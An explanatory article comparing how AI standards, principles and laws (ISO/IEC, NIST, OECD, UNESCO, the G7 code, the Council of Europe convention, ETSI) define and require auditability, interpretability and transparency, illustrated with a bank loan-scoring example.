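# Auditability and interpretability requirements in AI standards and principles

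## What do auditability and interpretability mean?

Auditability and interpretability are properties that governments, standards bodies and companies ask of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A system is auditable when an independent outsider can check it, and the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. It is interpretable when people can understand what its outputs mean and why it produced them. The two are easy to confuse, but a system can have either without the other. Both appear in ethical principles, technical standards and laws such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024.

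Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loan applications. The model takes in an applicant's income, debts, employment and payment history and returns a score, and the bank refuses everyone who scores below 70. The model is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical settings that it acquired in training. The bank logs every application, every score and the version of the model in use. It also keeps records of how its engineers trained the network, and it lets an outside auditor submit invented applications. The auditor can rerun last March's applications and compare the scores with the log, check that staff applied the cutoff evenly, or change only an applicant's sex and see whether the score changes. The model is therefore auditable, at least for these checks, but it is not interpretable, because neither the auditor nor anyone at the bank can tell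 from its millions of settings why a particular person scored 58.

A smaller bank might use a scorecard that fits on an index card. It gives 40 points for two years in the same job, 35 for a year without a missed payment and 25 for debts below a third of income, and the bank lends to applicants who score at least 70. An applicant with a new job, clean payments and low debts gets 60. The scorecard is interpretable because anyone who can add can see why the bank refused and what would have changed the answer. The bank's use of it is not auditable, however, because the bank keeps no applications, no scores and no record of when it last changed the points. If the applicant complains a year later, an auditor can study the current scorecard but cannot establish whether the bank used that one, or any scorecard, when it refused the loan.

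### The basic terms

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent, evidence-based evaluation that typically tests compliance with pre-existing standards, regulations or ethical guidelines. Without such criteria, an auditor cannot determine whether a system passed. The definition uses "independent" loosely, since Verma and colleagues also count internal audits by an organisation's own audit team, although they report that outsiders do not find these credible.

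Auditability is then whatever makes such a check possible, both features of the system and the records, documents and access that its owner maintains. The smaller bank's failure was in its record-keeping, which no change to the scorecard would have fixed. *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, an earlier list from researchers on fairness in machine learning, calls for third parties to be able "to probe, understand, and review the behavior of the algorithm". It names detailed documentation, suitable programming interfaces and permissive terms of use as means to that end. Terms of use matter because a vendor whose contract forbids test queries can block an audit of even a well-documented system.

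Traceability is the ability to reconstruct a system's history and operation from its records, and logging is the automatic recording of events while the system runs. Logs alone do not give traceability. *AuditMAI* (2024) points out that traces typically come from very different components in different formats, and that someone has to integrate them before they yield any insight. At the bank, the application form, the credit-bureau lookup and the model may each write a separate log, and an auditor who cannot match entries across the three cannot reconstruct what happened with any single loan.

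Transparency means communicating appropriate information about a system to those with a stake in it. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) observes that transparency does not guarantee understanding, because it can simply mean that the information is available. The first bank could publish every setting of its neural network without helping its customers understand it.

Interpretability is how well a person can understand what an output means and why the system produced it. Explainability is the property of a system that lets a given audience understand the reasons for its behaviour. The two overlap, and either can concern the whole model (a "global" explanation, such as the scorecard itself) or one decision (a "local" one, such as the sum that came to 60). Writers have distinguished the two terms in several incompatible ways.

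### Four vocabularies

The following documents show how far usage varies. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) jointly published a general vocabulary, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), usually known as 22989, and later a more specialised text, TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out its terms in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published ethics guidelines in 2019, which Verma and colleagues quote on both auditability and explanation. *Building Symbiotic AI* (2025) reports the definition of "interpretable" from a text the group published in 2020.

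| Document | Transparency | Explainability | Interpretability | Auditability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | Appropriate information is available to stakeholders | The system expresses the important factors behind its results in a form humans can understand | No section of its own among the trustworthiness concepts | No section of its own among the trustworthiness concepts |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) | Appropriate information reaches stakeholders | A given audience can comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour | Falls under explainability; "intrinsic interpretability" is a separate term for models with an intelligible structure | Not among the defined terms |
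| NIST framework (2023) | Information is available to people who interact with the system: "what happened" | A representation of the mechanisms underlying operation: "how" | The meaning of output in the light of the system's purpose: "why" | Not among the listed characteristics of trustworthy AI |
| EU expert group (2019) | Covers data, systems and business models | Explanations suit the stakeholder concerned | In the 2020 text: a person can understand the system correctly and assign meaning to its outputs | Enables assessment of algorithms, data and design processes; serves accountability |

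Sources disagree about whether explainability or interpretability covers why a system made a decision. NIST assigns "why" to interpretability and "how" to explainability. ITI (2022), a trade association of technology companies, adopts the 22989 definition of explainability and says it answers "why" the system decided as it did. But further down the same page, ITI uses the word differently, offering a "helpful conceptual distinction" in which explainability is more about the how and interpretability more about the cause. If a contract obliged the first bank to use an "explainable" model, a good description of how the network computes its scores would largely meet the requirement under NIST's definition, while under the 22989 definition the bank would have to name the factors that weighed on the result.

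ISO/IEC TS 6254 makes no distinction between the two terms. It uses "explainability" as an umbrella term and notes that "some circles" call the same thing interpretability. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) does distinguish them. It defines a system as interpretable if a reasonably skilled user can understand its output, and how it came from the input, without any explanation. A system is explainable if it automatically produces something with "the syntactic form of an explanation". By this test the index card is interpretable but not explainable, and the neural network becomes explainable once the bank attaches a program that prints reasons, even if those reasons are false. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) divides the terms by audience. Transparency is for people without a technical background, while explainability and interpretability need only satisfy experts in the relevant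 domain. A loan officer would count as such an expert, but most applicants would not.

ISO/IEC TS 6254 gives separate names to two meanings of "black box". A closed box is a system from which one can programmatically obtain only the outputs. An opaque box is one that is not intrinsically interpretable. A model with millions of parameters is usually opaque, even when anyone may inspect it. A vendor who sells the index card as an online service and keeps the points secret has built a closed box that is not opaque, while the neural network with its settings published is opaque but not closed. Providing access opens a closed box but does not make an opaque one interpretable, so a rule against "black boxes" that does not specify which kind it means could be satisfied by opening the files of a model that nobody understands.

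"Explanation" is an even looser term. For ISO/IEC, an explanation may express a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the decision, or a justification, which is information sufficient to choose that decision, with no assumption about what actually affected it. Suppose the network marked an applicant down for living in a certain district, but the refusal letter cites high debts. If debts that high would be enough for a refusal, the letter contains a justification and therefore an explanation in the standard's sense, though most applicants would think the debts were the actual reason.

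ISO/IEC even changed its definition of transparency between 22989 and TS 6254. Orange's *Explainability of artificial intelligence systems* restates the 22989 definition as meaning that appropriate information "is made available" to stakeholders. In TS 6254, ISO/IEC replaced "made available" with "communicated". A website notice would seem to meet the older wording more easily.

*Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, compared seven documents, including ISO/IEC 22989, the expert group's guidelines and the AI Act, and concluded that no two share a completely compatible conception of transparency. It checked each document against criteria such as whether the text ties transparency to training data or names regulators as an audience. At least two researchers read each document, and a larger group settled disagreements. Only four of the documents explicitly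 name testing or auditing organisations among those who should receive information. This was a pilot study, and the researchers acknowledge that it required some interpretation, but its conclusion is consistent with the differences between the definitions. The definitions may also change again, because NIST is revising its framework and ISO/IEC are preparing two amendments to 22989.

### Does an audit need an interpretable model?

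Verma and colleagues hold that a system is auditable if outsiders can systematically evaluate it against set standards, "regardless of whether the system is inherently transparent or explainable". On this view the two-bank example is just what one should expect. The rival view makes explainability one of the ingredients. Li and Goel (2024), in *Making It Possible for the Auditing of AI*, reviewed academic and regulatory work on AI audits, and they list the things that enhance auditability as "traceability, accessibility, reproducibility, transparency, understandability, and explainability". *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025) takes a similar line, more cautiously: auditability "may require" transparency, for example through explainability methods and traceability. (The same text later credits auditability with ensuring traceability, so it is not quite clear which comes first.)

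In an earlier *Wired* article, *High-Stakes AI Decisions Need to Be Automatically Audited*, Etzioni and Li recommended auditable AI over explainable AI. Outsiders would query an auditable system with hypothetical cases, asking, for example, what happens if the loan applicants live in a historically minority neighbourhood. Etzioni and Li argued that such questions from a neutral outsider guard against bias much better than explanations that the developer controls.

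The two positions are closer than they look. Li and Goel write about what *enhances* auditability, so a system could still be auditable to some degree without it, and Verma and colleagues themselves call explainability a "critical" contributing factor. Most of the remaining disagreement depends on the criterion the auditor has to apply. If the bank must keep every score for two years, the auditor needs only the archive. If identical applications must get identical scores, test access is enough, as it is for Etzioni and Li's question about neighbourhoods. But if the reasons in a refusal letter must be the ones that actually lowered the score, the auditor has to know what lowered it, and the logs of an opaque model will not show that. This last criterion is realistic, because US law, as Orange notes, obliges banks to give a reason when they refuse credit. Verma and colleagues therefore seem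 to be right about the concept, while Li and Goel's list is a better guide to how many different audits a given system will support.

### What force the documents have

A bank's obligations depend on which of roughly six kinds of document the term appears in, because a definition is not binding by itself.

Principles, such as the expert group's guidelines, state broad aims. The breadth is often deliberate. *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, for example, leaves some terms "purposefully under-specified" so that its list applies widely. Frameworks such as NIST's give more detail on methods, but they are voluntary, and NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement.

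ISO and IEC issue a technical specification, such as TS 6254, when a subject is still developing or agreement on a full international standard is not yet possible. A management-system standard sets requirements for an organisation's processes. The main example for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, and outside bodies can certify a company against it. Such a certificate would cover how the bank runs its AI work, but not whether the loan model is interpretable.

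A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, products that follow it have a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Not every European standard has this status. The European standards body CEN approved ISO/IEC 22989 as a European standard in June 2023. National standards bodies had to adopt it by the end of that year and withdraw any conflicting national standard, but this gave a bank no duty to use the vocabulary and no legal benefit for doing so. The British edition states that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations".

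Only a law that has passed binds everyone within its scope. Members of Congress introduced the US Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019, 2022 and 2023, but it did not become law. *Outsider Oversight* correctly calls it "proposed", while Verma and colleagues describe it as enacted. Even a law in force may leave much undecided. Genovesi and colleagues note that the AI Act sets high-level requirements for transparency and leaves the concrete technical measures to standards.

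The verb in a provision shows whether it is binding. ISO and IEC's drafting rules use "shall" for a requirement, which anyone claiming conformity must meet, and "should" for a recommendation, which they need not follow. "May" grants permission and "can" states a possibility. In a voluntary standard, "the bank shall keep logs" therefore binds only a bank that has chosen to claim conformity, or whose contract or regulator requires it to follow the standard. In the articles of an EU law, "shall" creates a legal duty. The recitals, which are numbered explanations before the articles, mostly use "should" and create no duties. Even careful writers sometimes confuse requirements with recommendations. Verma and colleagues write that the developers of AI systems "are also recommended" to establish an internal audit function, but two pages later they write that the AI Act requires one. The Act's articles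 require the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, not an internal audit function.

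## What do the international AI principles ask for?

Five international documents issued between 2019 and 2024 deal with the transparency and accountability of AI systems. Two, the EU expert group's guidelines and a UNESCO recommendation, explicitly call for auditability. The other three use related terms such as traceability, testing and oversight. All five attach conditions to explanation, and these conditions are worded similarly but differ in meaning.

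### Guidelines and recommendations, 2019 to 2021

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group published its guidelines in 2019. As Genovesi and colleagues summarise them, they contain seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including transparency and accountability. The expert group put traceability and explanation under transparency, and auditability under accountability. It held that systems affecting fundamental rights should be open to independent audit, and that people should be able to demand an explanation suited to their expertise when a system significantly affects their lives. The guidelines address everyone who develops, deploys or uses AI. They are voluntary and are followed up mainly through an assessment list that organisations complete themselves.

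The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 and revised them in May 2024. Their formal title is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD asks "AI actors", meaning those who play an active role in a system's lifecycle, to provide "meaningful information, appropriate to the context, and consistent with the state of art". To help affected people understand an output, AI actors should give plain information on "the sources of data/input, factors, processes and/or logic" behind it "where feasible and useful". They should also provide information that enables people harmed by an output to challenge it, and the clause on this does not include the "feasible and useful" condition.

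Suppose the bank with the neural network has to apply this. Because of the "and/or", it could tell a refused applicant only that it used income, debts, employment and payment history, without giving a reason for the refusal. It might even argue that explaining a model with millions of settings is not feasible. But it would still have to give the applicant enough information to challenge the refusal, and the applicant probably couldn't do that without knowing at least roughly what counted against them. The Principles contain no rule for resolving this tension.

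The OECD asks AI actors to ensure that datasets, processes and decisions are traceable, so that someone can analyse the system's outputs and respond to inquiries. Traceability records would be useful to an auditor, but the text does not use the word "audit" or specify who may make an inquiry or who must answer it. The OECD expanded the text on traceability in its 2024 revision and moved it to the principle on accountability.

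OECD recommendations are not legally binding, but they express a political commitment, and the OECD expects the governments that adhere to them to do their best to follow them. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions endorse the Principles, including the EU. An OECD committee must report on their implementation by May 2029, five years after the revision, and at least every ten years after that. These reports cover the Recommendation as a whole, not any particular company's system. The 2024 report found the Principles "significant and useful" as a reference for national policy, though the OECD was assessing its own work.

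UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, issued its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. All 193 member states adopted it, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. It goes further than the OECD on audits. Under the Recommendation, technical and institutional designs "should ensure auditability and traceability", particularly so that people can address conflicts with human rights. Governments should also set up a procedure for ethical impact assessments, particularly for public authorities, with oversight mechanisms that allow "the assessment of algorithms, data and design processes". This phrase matches the EU expert group's account of auditability, but UNESCO adds external review. The Recommendation also encourages states to consider certification schemes, which might include different levels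 of audit.

UNESCO makes explanation depend on what is at stake. A decision should come with a "meaningful explanation" if its effect on someone is not temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low-risk. A loan refusal would plausibly meet this test, unlike a film recommendation. People should also be able to get the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and freedoms, and to put their case to a member of staff who can correct it. UNESCO adds that the level of explainability should be "appropriate to the context and impact", because explainability may conflict with privacy, safety or security. It mentions feasibility only later, among the things states should consider when they set "clear requirements" for explainability.

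Most of the UNESCO text addresses governments. To follow up, UNESCO committed to developing one method for "interested" states to assess their readiness and another for carrying out ethical impact assessments. Both are offered as help, and neither gives UNESCO a way to check whether a country's AI systems are auditable.

### A code for companies and a treaty for states

In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, issued a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems, following talks known as the Hiroshima Process. The code calls on developers to test their systems, partly through independent outsiders, and to make datasets, processes and development decisions traceable. They should also publish transparency reports clear enough to help users interpret a system's output. To follow up, the OECD opened a reporting framework in February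 2025. Companies answer a common questionnaire about how they apply the code, and the OECD publishes their answers. Participation is voluntary, and the answers are the companies' own statements rather than the results of an audit.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, chose a treaty instead. Its framework convention, opened for signature in Vilnius (Council of Europe, 2024), uses the binding "shall" throughout, but the duties fall on states. Under Article 8, each party must have adequate requirements for transparency and oversight, suited to the context and the risks, but can decide what those requirements contain. Article 9 requires parties to ensure accountability for adverse impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, again without specifying how.

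Article 14, on remedies, is more concrete. States must take measures to ensure that relevant information about systems that could significantly affect human rights is documented and given to bodies authorised to see it. Where appropriate, the affected people should get it too, and it must be sufficient for them to contest a decision made using the system. Article 16 adds documentation of risks and, where appropriate, testing before first use. None of these articles mentions an audit. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) lists audits, along with ethical guidelines and education programmes, among the many things that oversight "can potentially consist of". A state could therefore presumably comply with Article 8 without requiring audits.

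The same *Explanatory Report* makes explanation "subject to technical feasibility" and to the generally acknowledged state of the art. An explanation might be a list of the factors that a system takes into account. The report concedes that even a system's designers often cannot trace the precise path to a result, and concludes that transparency in such cases is a matter of degree. It uses "explainability" for why a system produces a result and "interpretability" for how, the reverse of NIST's usage.

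The convention covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf, but its reach into the rest of the private sector varies by country. For other companies, each party must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen to apply the principles, Ukraine has chosen to take other measures, and the EU has declared that it will apply the principles through its AI Act. National defence is outside the convention, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Each party must report on its activities to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically afterwards.

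The Council of Europe (2026) describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind, and counted 21 signatories after Albania signed in June 2026. According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the convention enters into force about three months after five ratifications, including three by member states of the Council of Europe. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, whose latest entry is Albania's signature, shows only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026, and no date of entry into force. As of June 2026, the only one of the five documents designed to be binding therefore still needed at least four more ratifications, including three by member states, because the EU is not a member state of the Council.

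### Auditability by name and in substance

| Document | What would help an outsider check a system | Main condition on explanation |
|---|---|---|
| EU expert group (2019) | Auditability; independent audit where fundamental rights are at stake | Significant effect on people's lives; suited to the person's expertise |
| OECD Principles (2019, revised 2024) | Traceability, for analysis and responses to inquiry | "Where feasible and useful" |
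| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | Auditability, traceability and external review | "Appropriate to the context and impact" |
| G7 code (2023) | Independent testing and traceability | Reports clear enough for users, as appropriate |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Documentation for authorised bodies; audits are optional | Technical feasibility and the state of the art |

A document's use of the word "auditability" is a poor guide to how much it would help an auditor. UNESCO and the EU expert group both use the word, but neither sets the criteria an auditor would need. The Council of Europe does not use it in its articles, but Article 14 would give authorised bodies documents to examine, which is a large part of auditability.

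The duty to explain also depends on different conditions. UNESCO ties it to the stakes, so it grows with the possible harm, whatever model the bank uses. A duty tied to feasibility may shrink when the bank picks a more complicated model, depending on whether the bank has to explain the model or the decision. Explaining this particular neural network may not be feasible, but explaining a lending decision is, since the smaller bank does it with an index card. Neither the OECD's text nor the Council of Europe's settles which reading is right, and a developer will naturally prefer the one that takes its choice of model as given.

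### Seven documents, 24 criteria

The comparison by Genovesi and colleagues, which found no two documents with fully compatible conceptions of transparency, rests on 24 criteria, such as whether a document relates transparency to explanations of particular outputs. Besides the expert group's guidelines, the AI Act and the ISO/IEC vocabulary 22989, it covers four documents:

- the OECD's Framework for the Classification of AI Systems (2022), a tool for sorting AI systems, which is a different document from the AI Principles;
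- VDE SPEC 90012 (2022), a German engineering association's scheme for describing how trustworthy a product is;
- a guideline on designing trustworthy AI from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS;
- IEEE 7000 (2021), an engineering standard on ethical concerns in system design generally.

A "yes" meant that a document "distinctly" adopts an idea, so the researchers could count a clear implication as well as an explicit statement. At least five of the seven researchers took part in settling each disagreement, and they entered "unclear" where they could not fully agree. They also used "unclear" for texts that support an idea only implicitly, so the label may reflect the wording, disagreement among the researchers, or both. They do not report how often a document's initial raters agreed, which would have been direct evidence on whether separate assessors read these texts in the same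 way.

| Document | Yes | No | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | 21 | 3 | 0 |
| Fraunhofer guideline | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| EU expert group | 17 | 3 | 4 |
| OECD classification framework | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| VDE SPEC 90012 | 14 | 3 | 7 |
| IEEE 7000 | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 115 | 28 | 25 |

Only five criteria got a "yes" for all seven documents. They all set transparency requirements for development and for operation, relate transparency to training data, say that information should fit its audience, and name users as an audience. All but IEEE 7000, which is not specific to AI, also relate transparency to explaining particular outputs. The documents agree less on matters that an auditor would care about. Only three relate transparency to what a model has learned in training (its "weights" or "features"), and only the AI Act and VDE SPEC 90012 name regulators among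 those who should receive information. VDE SPEC 90012, which is meant to make the classification of AI systems reproducible, also has the most "unclear" ratings.

Genovesi and colleagues conclude that the requirements differ considerably and are often vague. They say this is partly because the documents mostly define transparency by the measures they propose, without first stating its purpose. For example, all seven call for information that suits its audience, but several don't clearly identify those audiences.

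The ratings are not entirely consistent. Under the researchers' rules, a document can get a "yes" for naming a particular audience, such as users, only if it also gets a "yes" for defining specific audiences. ISO/IEC 22989 and IEEE 7000 each got a "no" for defining audiences but have six "yes" ratings between them for naming particular ones. The article also describes the OECD framework as an exception on requirements for development and operation, but the framework is rated "yes" for both. Correcting these inconsistencies would change a few counts, but the documents would still disagree.

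The selection of documents is a more serious limit. The researchers chose documents relevant to Europe for this pilot study, in discussions that grew out of Germany's standardisation roadmap for AI. The seven they chose include only one of the five international documents, the expert group's guidelines. The researchers also derived their criteria from these seven documents, so the comparison could not reveal an aspect of transparency that all seven neglect.

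### Why the wording is loose

Some of the vagueness is intentional. The principles in the Council of Europe convention are, in its drafters' words, "purposefully drafted at a high level of generality", so that states can apply them flexibly as circumstances change. The convention also had to be acceptable to governments with very different legal systems, and its signatories include Japan, Ukraine, Uruguay and the United States. If it had required every automated refusal to list the three factors that weighed most, each government would have had to consider whether the rule was workable for its courts, its banks and its law on trade secrets, and any of them might have refused to sign. The clause on private companies gives states a choice, whereas a single rule might have kept some of them out. UNESCO needed a text for 193 states, and its Recommendation acknowledges that they are at "different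 stages of readiness".

The same sentence also has to fit every sector. A list of factors may be a good explanation for someone refused a loan, but it would be of little use to a doctor looking at a scan in which a system has found cancer cells. For the doctor, Genovesi and colleagues suggest highlighting the relevant part of the image or showing similar images. The *Explanatory Report* requires states to balance transparency against privacy, trade secrets and national security, and that balance is also unlikely to be the same in policing as in lending.

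Precise requirements therefore have to come from elsewhere, and two of the documents call for technical standards. The OECD asks governments to promote global standards for trustworthy AI. UNESCO wants international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", so that assessors can determine objectively how far a system complies.

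## What do ISO, IEC and IEEE standards require?

UNESCO asked for standards with "measurable, testable levels" of transparency, but most published standards on the subject don't set such levels. ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes ways to explain an AI system, ISO/IEC 12792 lists information that someone could disclose about it, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI work. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has a short specification on documentation and logging. The two schemes that grade the system itself are IEEE 7001, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, and VDE SPEC 90012, from the German engineering association VDE. All six documents are voluntary.

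Reading these standards often costs money. ISO/IEC (2025) lists TS 6254 at 204 Swiss francs. The free previews of TS 6254 and 12792 contain only the opening clauses and a table of contents. ETSI publishes its specification for free, and IEEE offers 7001 through a free-access programme.

### Choosing an explanation

ISO/IEC published TS 6254 in September 2025 to help people comply with rules on explainability, whatever term the rules use. A bank using it, for example, would roughly in this order establish who needs an explanation and why, plan for it over the system's life, describe the kind of explanation required, and pick a method that produces it.

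The specification covers a dozen kinds of stakeholder, from developers to regulators. Developers need explanations that refer to the system's inner workings because they can change the system. For a loan applicant, who cannot, ISO/IEC consider it more useful to emphasise things that the applicant can understand and control. Such an explanation "can optimize for comprehension (and control) over faithfulness", where faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model did.

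The refusal letter in the earlier example could be an explanation of this kind. It cites high debts but leaves out the penalty for the applicant's district. If the network deducted 20 points for the district and 15 for the debts, the letter is good advice, because clearing the debts would raise a score of 58 to 73 and is easier than moving house. But an auditor who relied on the letter would miss the district deduction, which is larger and might be discriminatory.

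Auditors and regulators each have their own entry among the stakeholders, but both entries must be short because they begin on the same page as those for six other groups. Of the general aims that ISO/IEC list, "ensuring that a decision was taken for the right reasons" is the closest to an auditor's. Another aim, strengthening confidence in the system, could work against the auditor because a persuasive explanation can also strengthen confidence in a bad model.

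The life-cycle clause covers a system from the first idea to its retirement. For several stages, it separates work on the component that produces explanations from the use of explanations in that stage. During testing, for example, the bank would check whether its program for printing reasons works, and would also use the reasons to look for faults in the network, such as a deduction for the applicant's district.

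ISO/IEC next list the properties of the explanation, which include the audience's expertise, scope, completeness, depth and form. The form may be numeric, visual, textual or based on examples. For a refusal letter, the bank might specify a lay audience, a single decision and plain text. An engineer investigating a fault might want numbers for thousands of decisions. ISO/IEC then group the methods into four main families and include a shorter clause on explaining data.

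| Family | Methods it includes | What the bank could do |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical analysis | Error analysis; ablation, which means removing a part and observing the effect | Take the district out of the inputs and see how the scores change |
| Post hoc methods | Local and global analysis of a model after training | Estimate how much each input contributed to one applicant's score |
| Inherently interpretable components | Legible models; models with explicit knowledge | Replace the network with a scorecard |
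| Architecture- and task-driven methods | Multi-step processing; rationales as an extra output | Train the network to output a reason with each score |

With a scorecard, an auditor can see the rule that produced the score. If a network instead outputs a reason alongside its score, that reason might be accurate, but someone would have to check it, and researchers disagree about how well such checks work.

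ISO/IEC define two terms that could serve as measures. Simulatability is people's ability to work out the system's output in their heads from the information provided, as they can with the scorecard. Behavioural accuracy is the match between the outcomes that an explanation leads to and the system's actual decisions. To test the second, the bank could show loan officers its printed reasons for 100 past applications, hide the decisions and ask the officers to guess them. If they guessed 92 correctly, behavioural accuracy would be high, but the reasons could still be wrong. For example, if almost everyone in the penalised district also had high debts, "high debts" would predict the refusals well even though the network had relied on the district.

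Neither definition includes a minimum score. TS 6254 describes methods that "can be used" and sets no pass mark, so a bank could follow it carefully and still produce an explanation that its customers misunderstand. The specification ends with an annex of about four pages on concerns and limitations. In a draft that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated that March, the annex's headings include confirmation bias, over-interpretation, excessive persuasion, privacy and information overload. The annex is "informative", which in a standard means that it contains no requirements.

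### What to disclose

ISO/IEC 12792, published in November 2025, deals with information about the whole system. It sorts this information into four levels:

- context, such as effects on workers, consumers and the environment;
- the system, including its intended purpose, its limitations, uses to avoid, logging and test results;
- the model, including the type of technology, the input features and the training procedure;
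- the datasets, including their origin, known biases and preparation.

The standard links these items to the aims of different stakeholders. A customer needs them to judge whether a system suits its situation, and an auditor needs them to assess whether the system meets the applicable requirements. The documentation can also be modular. If the bank built a loan assistant on someone else's general-purpose model, it could write its own documentation for the system, refer to the developer's documentation for the model, and leave out the developer's advice on unrelated uses.

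CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025) is the European edition of ISO/IEC 12792, with the text unchanged. National standards bodies had to adopt it by May 2026. As with the European edition of the 22989 vocabulary, this did not oblige companies to use the standard.

No organisation has to disclose every item. The standard gives examples of items that may be inappropriate or impossible to release, such as proprietary source code, or the name of a dataset's funder when a contract forbids disclosing it. An organisation can also weigh the costs and benefits of each disclosure and "define the appropriate level of transparency needed for its specific use case". Two auditors using the taxonomy as a checklist would probably agree on which items the bank had published, but they would have much less guidance on whether it should have published the others.

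The standard is also inconsistent about what transparency means. In the introduction, stakeholders "receive" relevant information, but a later clause returns to the looser wording of ISO/IEC 22989, in which the information is "made available".

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025), also known as TS 104 224, is shorter and has firmer requirements. "Explicability" is ETSI's preferred word for explainability. The documentation must state the purpose of the system, the source of its data and how the developer verified it, the role of each data source, and who is liable for correcting errors. ETSI also strongly recommends documenting the methods used to judge data quality, including how the developer identifies and corrects bias. The documentation is meant to give a layperson a reasonable understanding of the main data flows and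 processing steps.

An assessor could quickly check whether these four elements are present, but judging their quality is harder. For example, ETSI says that "it should be impossible to interpret the system purpose in more than one way". If the bank writes that its system "estimates whether an applicant will repay", one assessor might accept the sentence, while another might object that "repay" could mean paying every instalment on time or paying everything back eventually.

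ETSI also requires the documentation to identify which events the system logs, and each log record must contain enough information to identify what triggered the event. ETSI recommends, but does not require, that the record include the time, the software version, the hardware and the data involved. It does not ask for a detailed record of every decision, because that could overload a fast system. If the bank did log each refusal, "score below 70" would arguably identify the trigger. The specification does not require the bank to record why the score was 58. ETSI describes several research methods for explaining individual decisions, but does not require any of them.

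The clause on accuracy is more concrete and says that the designer must publish the expected accuracy and how it is measured. ETSI suggests precision, the share of positive decisions that were correct, and recall, the share of true cases that the system found. In one of its examples, a system is given a picture of twelve dogs and ten cats and labels eight animals as dogs, five of them correctly. Its precision is 5/8, or 62.5%, and its recall is 5/12, or about 42%.

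The bank would have trouble measuring recall. If a positive decision means granting a loan to someone who will repay, recall is the share of all such applicants who got a loan. But the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. ETSI acknowledges that both measures are reliable only on cases with known answers, so the bank could publish a figure for a test set but could not confirm it from its own lending.

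ETSI's formula for trust adds up "trust values" for the relationships within a system, but ETSI leaves the metrics for those values "for further study", so nobody can yet calculate the total. A separate ETSI committee is working on how to test requirements of this kind. Its chair acknowledged in *Harmonized Documentation Guidelines for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Jankovic, 2026) that current standards provide "high-level guidance". Jankovic presented two ETSI projects. One turns requirements into auditable metrics and collects evidence continuously. The other is on documentation, and the committee plans to refine that project's quality measures in 2027.

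### Managing the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and processes for AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024) reproduces the international text without changes. An organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct failures. An annex then lists 38 "controls", which are measures for dealing with risks. Three of them are particularly relevant to auditors and users:

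- **Event logs.** The organisation must determine at which stages of a system's life it keeps logs, and at the minimum it must keep them while the system is in use.
- **Technical documentation.** It must determine what each group, such as users, partners and supervisory authorities, needs, and provide it in an appropriate form.
- **Information for users.** It must determine what information users need and provide it.

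In each case, the organisation itself decides what is needed. An auditor can check that the bank made a decision and carried it out, but the control gives the auditor little basis for calling the decision wrong. Logging is the partial exception, because a system in use with no logs plainly fails. Even so, the control does not fix what a log must contain. The accompanying guidance suggests the date and time of each use and any outputs outside the intended range, and it ties retention partly to the organisation's own policies. (ISO and IEC treat logging separately in ISO/IEC 24970.)

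None of the 38 controls mentions explainability or interpretability. The closest passage, in the guidance on testing, suggests that an organisation define how it will evaluate whether people who make decisions with the system's outputs, or are subject to such decisions, "can adequately interpret" those outputs. The bank could, for example, show 20 loan officers a score of 58 and ask them what it means, how certain it is and when they should overrule it. Although the annex containing the guidance is formally "normative", the organisation only has to consider the guidance. It doesn't have to follow it or record why it didn't.

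The controls are optional in a more limited way, because every organisation must write a statement of applicability that lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies including or excluding each one. An organisation may exclude a control because its risk assessment found it unnecessary, or because no outside rule requires it. A bank that bought a finished model and never obtained training data itself might leave out the control on acquiring data. This flexibility is sensible for a standard that applies to organisations of every size, but it means that two certified companies may have quite different controls, and an outsider has to read the statement to know which ones apply.

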